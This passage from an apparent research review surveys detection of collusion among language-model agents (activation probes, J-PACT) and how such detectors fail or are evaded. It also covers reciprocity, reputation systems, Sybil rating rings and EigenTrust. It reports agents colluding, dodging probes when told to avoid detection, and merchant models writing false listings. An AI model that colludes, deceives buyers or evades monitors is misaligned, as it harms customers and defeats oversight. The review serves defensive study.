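An experiment on the card game gives stronger evidence that these internal words affect behaviour. The researchers swapped the strengths of two words, the labels for a negative count and a high count, in the receiving agent's activations. This raised the share of negative signals that the agent interpreted as high from 2% to 57%. Swapping random pairs of words had almost no effect.

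Molinari and Bettineschi also used the J-space to build a detector, J-PACT, that needs no labelled examples of collusion. It looks for pairs of agents that share words with each other more than with the rest of the group. It first calculates each word's fraction of an agent's J-space activation. Two agents' overlap on a word is the square root of the product of their fractions for that word. From this, J-PACT subtracts the average overlap between a member of the pair and an outsider, and it sets negative results to zero.

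Suppose "mislead" has a share of 0.04 in agent A, 0.09 in B, and 0.01 in both C and D. The overlap between A and B is √(0.04 × 0.09) = 0.06. A's overlap with C and with D is 0.02, and B's is 0.03, for an average of 0.025. "Mislead" therefore contributes 0.06 − 0.025 = 0.035 to the suspicion score of A and B. A word that has the same share in all four agents contributes nothing. J-PACT averages these differences over words, layers and turns, and the group's score is the highest score of any pair.

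The next table compares the AUROC of J-PACT with that of NARCBench's probes, averaged over the five combination rules.

| Model | Core, probes | Core, J-PACT | Transfer, probes | Transfer, J-PACT | Stego, probes | Stego, J-PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
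| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

J-PACT becomes more accurate with more of the conversation. Its average AUROC on Core rose from 0.78 after one round to 0.92 after three. But on Transfer it was close to guessing, probably because it had only one observation of each agent and the agents had different roles. Two honest reviewers share more words with each other than with the developer whose code they review, so a pair with the same role can look suspicious.

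With four agents, J-PACT also can't identify which pair is colluding. Comparing A and B with the outsiders C and D is the same as comparing C and D with the outsiders A and B, so the honest pair sometimes scores higher. In 99% of the Core runs it flagged, J-PACT selected either the colluding pair or the honest pair, compared with 33% for a random choice. An operator would have to investigate both pairs.

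### Honest agents that resemble colluders

In NARCBench, colluders have a secret instruction and honest agents don't, so a detector could score well by detecting only the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman tested for this by adding several kinds of honest agents that resemble colluders.

| Honest group | What its members receive |
|---|---|
| Private coordinators | Private instructions and a private channel, but for an honest purpose, such as making sure the committee examines all the evidence |
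| Refusers | The same instruction and invitation as colluders, plus a note that they have decided not to take part |
| Open partisans | A preference for the target, which they must disclose if they argue for it |
| Groups under cost pressure | A public message from the chair that the budget favours the target |

The committee test uses NARCBench's 50 scenarios, with three to eight agents per committee, and compares 1,000 collusion attempts with 1,900 honest episodes. A second test, on code review, has 504 attempts. Before episodes that only looked like collusion were added, a probe had reached a perfect AUROC of 1.00, but it had also flagged every lone agent that was instructed to collude but had no partner.

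A probe trained by NARCBench's method on the new data did poorly at separating colluders from the look-alikes. Its AUROC was 0.46 for colluders against refusers, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.60 for colluders against private coordinators. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of private coordinators, but only 19% of agents with no special instructions. In a task market, contractors that privately agree not to duplicate each other's work would presumably set off many false alarms.

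A probe trained with the look-alikes as honest examples caught 86% of collusion attempts before the vote at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and separated colluders from refusers perfectly. But it could have recognised the note about the refusal, which is also in a refuser's context. When the researchers removed the instruction, the note and the private messages and scored the same public messages again, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell less in the code-review test and with two other models, to between 0.75 and 0.80.

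This test has a weakness, since activations without the instruction are unlike any in the probe's training data, but another comparison supports the same conclusion. Some agents received the instruction but made no private deal and did not vote for the target. The probe still flagged 59% of these cases, compared with 90% when agents acted on the instruction and 5% when they refused it. It seems to respond mainly to an instruction that the agent hasn't refused, and less to whether the agent carries it out.

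J-PACT may have the same weakness. Colluding pairs in NARCBench share an instruction that the other agents lack, which could explain why they share words. Two agents coordinating privately would also share something that the rest of the group lacked, and Molinari and Bettineschi did not test J-PACT on such pairs.

### Two other ways to overrate a detector

Mohsin and Rahman identify two further pitfalls. One is letting the detector see the outcome. If researchers count collusion as successful only when every colluder votes for the target, a detector that reads the votes has almost been given the answer. A rule that flags any episode with a vote for the target had an AUROC of 0.99 after the vote but could detect nothing before it. This probably also explains why the transcript judges did so much better after the vote. Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring every attempt, including failed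 ones, before the outcome is known.

According to Mohsin and Rahman, NARCBench makes this mistake on Core. But Rose and colleagues write in their revised paper that they took Core activations from the three rounds of discussion before the vote. The criticism applies better to Transfer, where the activations come from the agents' final responses. Core still leaves out failed attempts, because the researchers kept only runs in which both colluders voted for the target.

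The remaining pitfall is comparing a probe with a text monitor as though both had the same evidence. To measure how well collusion can be detected from the public discussion, Mohsin and Rahman had a model label which option each message supported. Its labels matched the majority view of three people on 97% of 60 sampled messages. They then trained a classifier on every member's position in every round. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the classifier detected 5% of collusion attempts and the probe detected 86%. Among attempts in which no colluder publicly supported the target, the classifier detected none and the probe detected 77%.

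Monitors that read only the public record can catch more than the 5% that the paper describes as their ceiling. Its better transcript judge caught 25% of the same attempts, and a classifier based on word counts caught 20%, so the messages must contain clues beyond which option each agent supports. Comparing these monitors with probes is still unfair to the monitors, because activations reflect the private instruction as well as the public conversation. A probe can therefore score higher without being any better at recognising collusive behaviour.

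### Detecting the decision to collude

To isolate an agent's decision, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the collusion instruction and told them that following it was their choice. By the looser of two definitions, 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. Because every agent had the instruction, a probe trained on these choices can't use its presence to distinguish agents that joined from those that refused.

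The table compares three ways of training a probe. The last row gives the share of attempts caught before the vote at a 1% false-alarm rate, and the other rows give AUROC.

| Test | NARCBench's method | Trained with look-alikes | Trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instruction removed | not reported | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that chose to join against agents that chose to refuse | not reported | 0.86 | 0.98 |
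| Attempts caught | 6% | 86% | 45% |

The activations therefore contain some information about the decision, but too little for a reliable alarm. The 45% comes from the best of several versions of the probe, and the simplest caught only 19%. More training examples did not help. The worst false alarms came from private coordinators, which suggests that the probe partly detects private agreement, whether or not it harms anyone.

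Collusion can also come from training rather than instructions. To test this, Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned one copy of the model on colluders' replies and another on private coordinators' replies, then gave both the same honest instructions. The probe trained with look-alikes separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995, and the probe trained on free choices reached 0.93. A classifier that used only the words of the public messages reached 0.81.

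Neither probe was ready to use as an alarm in this test. At the threshold set on the earlier episodes, the first flagged every group with a collusive goal, but also 21% to 28% of honest groups. The second raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the collusive groups. The probes may also have responded to something else in the colluders' replies, such as their style, since the two copies differed in more than their goals.

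Mohsin and Rahman tentatively conclude that probes mostly detect an active collusive goal, wherever it came from. They found some support for this when they erased the probe's direction from colluders' activations, and the success rate of collusion fell from 41% to 26%. But adding that direction to refusers' activations did not make those agents collude, so the goal alone doesn't seem to determine what an agent does.

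Agents that know about a probe may also evade it. Telling all agents that a monitor was watching their internal states reduced the share of collusion attempts caught from 87% to 71%, and additionally telling colluders to avoid detection reduced it to 55%. Resetting the probe's threshold recovered much of the loss. Agents trained to defeat a probe might evade it more often, but the researchers did not test any.

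### Who can use these methods

The methods need very different access to the agents.

| Method | Access needed | Labelled examples of collusion | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript judge | The agents' messages | Optional | Misses what agents do not say in readable form |
| Probe | Every agent's activations | Required | May respond to the instruction rather than the behaviour |
| J-PACT | Every agent's activations and a Jacobian lens for their model | Not needed | Agents must share a model and a role |

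A company that runs a team of agents on an open-weight model has access to their activations, as does the provider of a closed model, but the provider's customers do not. A company that also writes the agents' instructions can read those instructions directly, so probing activations is most useful when someone else has tampered with an agent or when the agent developed a goal in training.

The company would still have to adjust the alarm to its own tasks. When Mohsin and Rahman set the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate on committees and applied it to code review, the rate rose to 2.5%. When they set it on code review and applied it to committees, the rate rose to 4%. Such an increase matters most when collusion is rare. The company can correct the threshold using honest episodes from the new task, without any examples of collusion.

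In a market where contractors have different owners and run on different models, probably nobody can see every contractor's activations. A model provider could monitor the contractors that use its models, but a ring might include contractors that use other providers' models. J-PACT can't compare agents that run on different models. The marketplace would usually have only the bids, the allocations and the messages sent through its channels.

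## How do reputation and reciprocity affect cooperation?

Repeated dealings can sustain collusion among contractors, but they also let agents help one another without a contract or payment. Sen (2002), in *Believing others*, studied self-interested agents that do each other's tasks in this way. Helping can be worthwhile when it takes the helper less effort than it saves the other agent and the favour is returned, either by the agent that received the help (direct reciprocity) or by others that have seen the helper's record (indirect reciprocity).

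### When does helping pay?

Suppose agent A is good at cleaning data and agent B is good at writing tests. In odd rounds B has data to clean, which would cost B 10 units of effort but costs A only 4. In even rounds A has tests to write, which would cost A 10 but cost B only 4. If A helps now, it spends 4 and saves 10 in the next round, which is worth 10δ today, where δ is the discount factor. As long as B helps only agents that help it, helping pays if

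10δ ≥ 4,

so δ must be at least 0.4. In general, δ has to be at least the cost of a favour divided by its value to the agent that receives it.

A can start the exchange without being sure that B will reciprocate. With δ at 0.9, a lasting exchange is worth about 26 to A, while A loses 4 if B never returns the favour. Helping a stranger once therefore benefits A on average if the chance that the stranger reciprocates is above about 13%.

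The best-known strategy of direct reciprocity is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. It handles mistakes badly. If A fails to help once because a message got lost, B refuses in the next round, A refuses in return, and the exchange ends. Generous tit-for-tat avoids this by sometimes helping after a refusal. If both agents forgive one refusal in three, the exchange resumes after two retaliatory refusals on average.

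Forgiveness also weakens the partner's reason to help. If A forgives a share g of refusals, B can expect some help whatever it does, so helping A is worthwhile for B only if 10δ(1 − g) ≥ 4. With δ at 0.9, A can forgive up to about 56% of refusals before B does better by never helping. Tit-for-two-tats, another forgiving strategy, refuses only after two refusals in a row, so a partner can exploit it by refusing every other favour.

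Sen objects to tit-for-tat because real favours differ in size. An exploiter can do a small favour for a tit-for-tat agent and then ask for a much larger one.

### Helping from past balances

Sen's agents avoid this by keeping a balance for every other agent, equal to the effort that agent has saved them minus the effort they have spent helping it. When another agent asks for help, they agree with probability

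1 / (1 + e^((C − βM − B)/τ)),

where C is the cost of the favour, M is the average cost of the helper's own tasks, and B is the balance. A higher β makes the helper more generous, and a lower τ makes it switch more sharply between helping and refusing.

For example, suppose M is 4, β is 0.5, τ is 0.75 and the favour costs 2. The agent then helps a stranger half the time. It almost always helps an agent that has already saved it 4, but if it has done an agent one such favour and got nothing back, it has only about a 6% chance of helping that agent again.

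In the main experiments, 100 agents each had 500 packages to deliver from a central depot. A delivery cost twice the distance, because the agent had to come back. An agent already travelling three units could carry another's package two units for an extra cost of 2, saving the other agent 4. Some agents were selfish, meaning they asked for help but never gave it.

With β at 0.5, reciprocating agents finished their deliveries sooner than selfish ones unless about 80% or more of the group was selfish. With β at 2, the selfish agents did better in every mix Sen tested, because each reciprocating agent did them several favours before it began to refuse. But when only 10% of the group was selfish, both kinds of agent did better with β at 2 than at 0.5. A lower β protects agents from freeloaders but makes them miss some good partnerships.

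Sen then let agents pool their balances, so that an agent could learn about freeloaders it had never met. This worked until the selfish agents lied, praising each other and criticizing the agents that had helped them. Once the liars made up more than 20% of the group, they overwhelmed the rest. The agents that believed them did about 75% more work than if they had never helped anyone.

The fix was for each agent to count only reports from agents with which it had a positive balance. When half the group was selfish and lied, reciprocating agents then needed 1,630 units of time on average and selfish ones 1,944, compared with roughly 2,000 for an agent working alone. Selfish agents still did slightly better than reciprocating ones when each agent had only a few dozen packages, because they could exploit many partners before their bad reputation spread. They also did better in a group of 500,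 which gave them more agents to exploit.

Sen's results depend on agents never changing their strategy and on helpful agents also being honest. They also come from a setting where any agent could do any task. In a market of specialists, an agent may have nothing to offer the one whose help it needs, so a balance of help given and received between the two is of little use.

### Four ways to sustain cooperation

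Sen programmed the agents to reciprocate, but nobody has written such a rule into a language model. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested whether six models would cooperate when cooperation could serve their own interests. They used four games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2.
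- In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to contribute to a shared fund.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name an amount from 2 to 5, and the one who names less earns a bonus at the other's expense.

Tewolde and colleagues instructed every model to maximise its own points and matched the models in every combination. In the table, 0 is what players earn if everyone is selfish and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which better-scoring models gradually replace worse-scoring ones. The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation because partners change every round.

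| Mechanism | How it works | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Players choose once | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | The same players meet again and see what each did in recent rounds | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, simple record | Partners change every round, and players see a new partner's recent games | 0.321 | not available |
| Reputation, extended record | Players also see the recent games of the partner's earlier partners | 0.227 | not available |
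| Mediation | Players may let a mediator choose for them, and know its plan in advance | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | Players may agree on payments that depend on what each of them does | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, the models nearly always made the selfish choice. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, often cooperated.

Repetition makes direct reciprocity possible. After each round there was an 80% chance of another. In the prisoner's dilemma, a 50% chance would have been enough for direct reciprocity, because a player who cooperates gives up half of what the other player gains.

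Players can delegate their choice to a mediator, which can cooperate for them if everyone delegates and defect for them otherwise. This removes the risk of being the only one to cooperate. Contracts change the payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma where two cooperators earn 2 each, a player who defects against a cooperator might earn 3. If a contract makes the defector pay the cooperator 2, the defector is left with 1.

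The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on the proposals. One good proposal was often enough for everyone to cooperate. Mediation scored lower than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and the small Qwen model often failed to delegate even when the winning proposal made delegating worthwhile.

Contracts need someone to enforce payments, and mediation needs a mediator that all players trust. Repetition needs neither, so its near-perfect score after selection is perhaps the most encouraging result for open markets. But the population reached that score because weaker models had largely disappeared, so a market that has to admit every owner's agent may stay closer to 0.587.

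None of these mechanisms distinguishes useful cooperation from a bidding ring. Three contractors could sign a contract that fines any of them who bids below 100, and it would work for the same reason as a contract that supports useful cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could support collusion.

### Why reputation did worse than repetition

In theory, reputation could also have sustained full cooperation in these games. Suppose A's next partner is a stranger, who helps with probability q if A has a good record and refuses otherwise. Helping B now is worthwhile for A if 10δq ≥ 4. With δ at 0.9, the stranger has to reward a good record at least 44% of the time.

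In the games with reputation, the models cooperated less with a player that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record yet. They punished bad records, making the selfish choice 80% to 100% of the time against a player that had just made it. A player that expects this treatment has little reason to build a good record.

Under reputation, the models other than Gemini made the selfish choice 50% to 100% of the time in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. Some of them also started selfishly under repetition, but there each player could see how its own partner responded. When partners change, one selfish choice can lead several strangers to retaliate, which damages the strangers' own records.

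The extended record should help with this problem, because it shows whether a player cheated a cooperator or punished a cheat. But it scored lower than the simple record, though the difference could be due to chance, since the reported margins are about 0.10 and 0.14 for the two scores. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models may handle long histories poorly. In further tests with the prisoner's dilemma, models cooperated more under reputation when they were shown fewer past rounds.

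In those tests, models under reputation also cooperated more when another round was less likely. The theory can't explain this, because a good record is worth less when future rounds are less likely. The models were probably not weighing future rounds in the way the condition assumes. Of the reasons they gave under reputation, 58% mentioned uncertainty about others' intentions, and none mentioned reciprocity.

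### Can models tell a generous partner from an exploitative one?

Direct reciprocity requires an agent to treat good and bad partners differently. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small open-weight models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, do this. Each model played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against fixed programs, some generous and some extortionate. An extortionate program cooperates just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for its partner, while taking most of the gains. For example, it can ensure that its gain over the payoff from constant mutual defection is three times its partner's.

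The main measure is the model's cooperation rate with generous programs minus its rate with extortionate ones. A model that cooperates 80% of the time with generous programs and 30% with extortionate ones scores 0.5, while one that cooperates 90% of the time with both scores 0. A second measure compares how often the model cooperates after mutual cooperation with how often it cooperates just after its partner has exploited it.

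Ordinary instruction-tuned models often kept cooperating with partners that exploited them, which Jung and colleagues call passive compliance. Models trained to reason at length instead gave too much weight to immediate rewards, which undermined cooperation that would have benefited them later. A brief reminder to maximise the total reward over all rounds made several of them reciprocate more, so they seem to have been capable of it already.

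Passive compliance may not always be a mistake. Against a fixed extortionate program, an agent earns most by always cooperating, because the program passes on a share of whatever it gains. Refusing makes sense if it could change the partner's behaviour or if other exploiters are watching. Because extortionate programs defect more often, plain tit-for-tat would score well on the main measure, so a high score doesn't prove that a model has recognised extortion.

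The models in this study have between 7 and 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models, so its findings may not apply to the agents that companies would trust with a budget. But Tewolde and colleagues used larger models and found that these models also often failed to act on an incentive that should, in theory, have been enough.

### Payment records in Diagon

In a job market, an agent's record of past conduct determines whether it gets work as well as whether it gets help. Liu and colleagues built the *Diagon* market, where each agent has one record of how generously it pays others for work and another of how well others have paid it. Each record is the average share of the winning bid that the agent posting the job finally paid.

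The market as a whole produced better work than agents that did all their own tasks, and 58% more surplus (the value of the work minus its computing cost) per completed task. It also reduced wealth inequality. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents have the same amount and close to 1 when one agent has nearly everything, was 0.33 in the market and 0.42 without trade. Reputation may have contributed to these results, but so did bidding and the matching of tasks to skills, and none of the reported conditions separates their effects.

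Agents that paid their contractors well tended to end up richer, with a correlation of 0.44. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the market gradually pushes out agents that underpay. But agents could also be paying in full because they are already doing well and can afford to.

Contractors' records were unreliable. Posters recognised excellent work and obvious failures but were poor judges of anything in between, and they underpaid 14% of adequate work. Each underpayment lowers the contractor's record, so a contractor can lose later jobs because an earlier poster misjudged its work.

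Other changes to the market had larger effects. When agents could see which model family their partners ran on, trade between families fell sharply, and quality and wealth did not rise as expected. When Liu and colleagues removed three agents every three rounds instead of one every six rounds, both quality and wealth fell. Faster turnover gives agents less time to build a record or benefit from one, though it also disrupts the market in other ways.

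### Do ratings entrench early winners?

The simulated market of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* has more conventional ratings. Each agent has a separate rating for every type of task, calculated as

(good evidence + W × market average) / (good evidence + bad evidence + W).

A job with a quality score of 0.9 adds 0.9 to the agent's total of good evidence and 0.1 to its total of bad evidence. Both totals shrink before each update, so recent jobs count most. An agent without a history starts at the market average, and W sets how much that average still counts once the agent has its own evidence.

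Suppose the average is 0.5, W is 1, and the old totals shrink by 15% at each update, as in one of the paper's experiments. A newcomer's rating is 0.5. An established agent that always delivers work worth 0.9 has a rating of about 0.85. In the baseline market, clients rank bids by

rating^0.6 × (budget / price)^0.4,

plus some random variation. To rank as high as the established agent, the newcomer has to bid about 45% of its price. But after a single job with a score of 0.9, the newcomer's rating rises to 0.70, and it needs to bid only 25% less. The main obstacle is therefore getting the first job. Agents in this market can also earn a rating without a client, because those that train take a benchmark test that counts towards it.

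AI agents can do several jobs at once, which makes it easier for a few of them to dominate. A human freelancer with the best rating soon runs out of time, but an agent can accept every job it wins. In simulations with 100 agents, the Gini coefficient was 0.70 when there was only one type of job and 0.24 when there were 64. The agents acted at random, so the concentration must have come from the market's rules. With more job types, an agent that had fallen behind in one could still build a rating in another.

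When language models competed, a high rating was not enough to win much work.

| Agent | Average rating (out of 5) | Average winning bid, as a share of the budget | Market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.34 | 0.55 | 15.0% |
| GPT-5 | 2.80 | 0.74 | 14.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.36 | 0.73 | 10.9% |
| Fixed rule that bids on the best-paid jobs | 3.33 | 0.80 | 5.2% |

GPT-OSS-120B won the largest share of the work by bidding low. The fixed rule had almost the same rating but won about a third as much, so the ratings seem to have left considerable room for competition on price.

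The rules of the market also affected how much agents invested in quality. When the platform published winning prices, bids fell from 71% to 61% of the budget, and agents generally spent less time on training. Under the standard flat fee, agents benefited from good work only through a better rating. Linking pay directly to quality raised the average benefit to clients from 0.31 to 0.66 and usually led agents to train more, which suggests that the rating alone was a rather weak incentive.

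Neither market was tested both with and without ratings, so it remains uncertain how much ratings help clients find the best agent. The simulations suggest three ways to limit entrenchment by giving newcomers a better chance: rating each skill separately, giving evidence less weight as it ages, and capping how many jobs one agent can hold at once.

### Penalties when nobody can check the truth

Both markets depend on someone being able to judge the finished work, even if badly, but often a platform learns only whether customers complain. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied this problem with language-model merchants that write their own product listings. The merchants were instructed to be honest, but under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the features they added were false.

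A platform that simply lowers a seller's reputation for every complaint also punishes honest sellers, because some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. Yang and colleagues propose a penalty of

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − t),

where D is the seller's complaint rate, r is its reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall strength. The tolerance t is slightly above the rate of mistaken complaints. In their simulation that rate was 5% and the tolerance 7.5%, so a seller with complaints from 6% of buyers lost nothing. The penalty also rises with reputation, because the simulation assumes that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less and so complain less often about the same lie. With λ at about 3.6, the same excess of complaints costs a top-rated seller 4.6 times as much as one with no reputation left.

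Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a constant penalty and 96% under a standard rating formula of the kind used in the simulated job market. The rule also gave the best overall result for buyers and honest sellers with all four models that Yang and colleagues tested, mainly because sellers that lied lost reputation and then sold less.

The penalty alone barely changed how much the merchants lied. They lied much less only when Yang and colleagues also added a note to their prompts after each drop in reputation, telling them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have hurt them. When the note stayed in memory, the share of false features fell by 57 to 62 percentage points in Gemma and Llama, the two models that lied most, and by 17 to 34 points in the other two. A general reminder to reflect, given at the same moments, had almost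 no effect.

Yang and colleagues call the result self-interested honesty, since merchants that never lost reputation never saw the note in their prompts and kept lying. That seems fair, but the incentive therefore worked only on agents prompted to notice it. A platform can impose the penalty on every seller, but it normally can't add notes to the prompts of other companies' agents, so for those sellers it would have to rely on the loss of sales.

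A seller could also limit its lies to keep complaints against it just under the tolerance. Models instructed to do this lied too much and lost their reputation, but Yang and colleagues calculate that a perfectly rational seller could mislead about 2% of buyers without penalty. If mistaken complaints rose from 5% to 20%, the tolerance would have to rise too, and such a seller could mislead about 12%. Yang and colleagues did not test colluding sellers, who might complain about an honest rival until the complaints exceeded the tolerance.

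## Can agents collude through ratings?

Honest ratings help agents find good partners, but colluding agents can fake ratings. They can praise one another, make false complaints about a rival, or do both through extra identities that pose as independent customers. When one owner uses many identities, it is called a Sybil attack. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents.

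Even a few false complaints can do harm. In the simulation by Yang and colleagues, a seller loses reputation once more than 7.5% of its buyers complain. If an honest seller has 200 buyers and 10 complain by mistake, rivals posing as buyers need only six more complaints to push it over the limit.

### Three traded ratings

Suppose contractor G does good work and contractor P does poor work. A customer who has hired both gives G 8 out of 10 and P 4. P then arranges with three partners to exchange ratings of 10, which lifts its average from 4 to 8.5, above G's 8. Using the median instead would raise P's score to 10, because its ratings are now 4, 10, 10 and 10. The median resists false ratings only when they are a minority, and they can easily be the majority for a contractor with few real customers.

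A better approach is to weight each rating by the rater's own standing. If X has a standing of 8 and P's partners, as newcomers, have 1 each, P's score is

(8 × 4 + 3 × 1 × 10) / (8 + 3) = 5.6,

and G is ahead again. But if standing is itself a plain average, the partners can raise theirs to 10 by praising one another. P's score then rises to 8.7, higher than it was without any weighting.

EigenTrust avoids this by calculating everyone's standing together. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it for file-sharing networks. Marcianò (2022), in *Accurate Colluding Agents Detection by Reputation Measures*, describes the principle. Each agent divides one unit of trust among the others, and its opinion counts in proportion to its own score. A few agents known to be reliable also receive some trust whatever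 their ratings. An agent's score is therefore

(1 − a) × (trust from other agents, weighted by their scores) + a × (its share of the starting trust).

Suppose a is 0.2, X and Y share the starting trust equally, and G divides its trust between them. X rates G 8 and P 4, so it gives two thirds of its trust to G and one third to P, while Y gives all of its trust to G. An honest P would divide its trust between X and Y, but a P in a ring gives its trust to its partners, who give all of theirs back to P.

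| Scoring rule | Situation | G | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Honest ratings only | 8 | 4 |
| Plain average | Three traded ratings | 8 | 8.5 |
| Weighted average | Partners are newcomers | 8 | 5.6 |
| Weighted average | Partners praise one another | 8 | 8.7 |
| EigenTrust | No ring | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| EigenTrust | Ring | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| EigenTrust | Ring, and one partner does a good job for Y | 0.15 | 0.26 |

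The ring doubles P's EigenTrust score by recycling the trust that X gave it, but it can't create more trust, so P would score the same with three hundred partners as with three. The ring's best option is to earn more trust from outside. In the last row, one partner does honest work for Y. Y rates the partner as highly as G, so it gives the partner half its trust. The partner passes that trust on to P, and P overtakes G. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues (2007) report that EigenTrust works well against three kinds of attack by coalitions, but poorly against one that combines two kinds of malicious participant, as this ring does.

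### Ratings in an open registry

Plain averages are already used to rate AI agents. ERC-8004 is a standard that lets anyone register an agent on a blockchain (a public ledger) and rate other people's agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 150,000 ratings made on three blockchains between the standard's launch and 13 May 2026. The standard includes a warning that unfiltered averages are open to Sybil attacks. It leaves users to choose which raters to count, but the services meant to judge the raters did not yet exist.

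The registry's only safeguard is that an agent's registered owner or operator can't rate it, and an owner can get around this by opening a new account. If 100 is the highest rating allowed, raising an average of m over n ratings to a target t takes

n × (t − m) / (100 − t)

top ratings, rounded up. For the median agent, one was enough to reach 90. On Base, the cheapest of the three blockchains, it cost $0.0027, while the median agent had received $0.70 in payments. The registry does not in fact limit ratings to 100, so a single false complaint can be devastating. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

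To look for Sybil attacks, Xiong and colleagues traced which account first funded each reviewer's account and flagged reviewers that shared a funder.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged | Ratings from flagged reviewers | Rated agents with no other ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% |
| BSC | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% |

A shared funder does not prove a shared owner, since a company might fund accounts for many unrelated customers. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by a median of 9 on BSC. Some of the flagged activity may therefore be automated rating with no clear beneficiary, rather than mutual praise. The ratings are still a poor basis for choosing a contractor, because at least 98.7% of them on each blockchain came with no evidence of a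 payment or a task.

### What does a rating ring look like?

Marcianò proposes a test for pairs of colluding agents that uses only the trust they give and receive. It flags two agents if they trust each other highly, if their trust in each other is similar, and if the other agents trust them little. The operator sets a threshold for each condition.

Marcianò illustrates the test with 12 agents. Agents 4 and 5 give each other about 90% of their trust, as do agents 6 and 7, and each of the four receives only about 0.02 units in total from everyone else. Agents 1, 2 and 3 also favour one another, giving each partner between 38% and 46% of their trust. But each receives about 1.5 units from outsiders, so the third condition keeps the test from flagging them. Without that condition, the test could flag some of the best agents in the group.

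This is a constructed example with very obvious colluders, so it can't show how often the test would be wrong in a real market. The test could also miss larger rings. Each agent has one unit of trust to give, so if four colluders each split theirs equally among the other three, each partner gets 0.33. A threshold of 0.35 would catch every pair in Marcianò's example but miss this ring. An operator could look for larger groups that keep most of their trust among themselves, but would then flag more teams of honest agents.

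A stable team of specialists with few outside customers is the hardest honest group to distinguish from a colluding ring. Suppose a translator, a fact-checker and an editor hire one another for every job because they work well together. Each gives the other two high ratings, and they have almost no other partners, so their ratings look just like those of a ring.

To help distinguish collusion from honest high ratings, the operator could have an independent judge grade a random sample of the partners' work without knowing who did it. If the partners rate one another 9 and the judge gives their work 8.5, there is little reason to suspect collusion, but a grade of 4 would be hard to explain innocently. A small gap is weaker evidence, since a partner may value things an outside judge can't see, such as not having to explain the job twice. The method needs a reliable judge of quality, which *Diagon*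 lacked for middling work.

### A clique that inflates its own usage

Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, build measured quality into the ranking itself. Their algorithm, AgentRank-UC, calculates two scores for each agent in much the same way as EigenTrust. The usage score depends on how often other agents call on it, and the competence score also takes account of success, quality, speed, cost and risk. The final score is proportional to

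usage^p × competence^(1 − p),

where p, between 0 and 1, sets how much usage counts. Because the scores are multiplied, an agent that is popular but incompetent ranks lower than it would on usage alone.

In one simulation of 36 periods, a clique of 5 to 10 mediocre agents inflated their usage by mostly calling on one another. The rankings influenced which agents others chose. The table gives the clique's final share of the total ranking score and the true competence of the ten highest-ranked agents outside the clique. The ranges cover three types of task.

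| Ranking method | Clique's share | Competence of the top ten others |
|---|---|---|
| Usage only | 0.14–0.17 | 0.77–0.83 |
| AgentRank-UC | 0.11–0.12 | 0.81–0.85 |
| Competence only | 0.08–0.09 | 0.82–0.86 |

AgentRank-UC cut the clique's share by between a fifth and a third compared with ranking by usage alone. Ranking by competence alone cut it further, so in this simulation including usage only gave the clique a way to cheat. Krishnamachari and Rajesh argue that usage helps when quality data is sparse or noisy. That may be true, but sparse or noisy quality data also gives the ranking less protection against the clique.

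The simulation also leaves out the most obvious attack, falsely reporting excellent results, which a real ring would presumably use. It draws each call's outcome from the agent's true competence and reports it truthfully, so clique members can exaggerate how often they work but not how well. The clique's members were slightly slower and riskier than average too, which lowered their competence scores for reasons unrelated to collusion. The paper's mathematical guarantee similarly assumes that collusion does not affect competence scores, and even then it proves only that a clique can't take the whole ranking.

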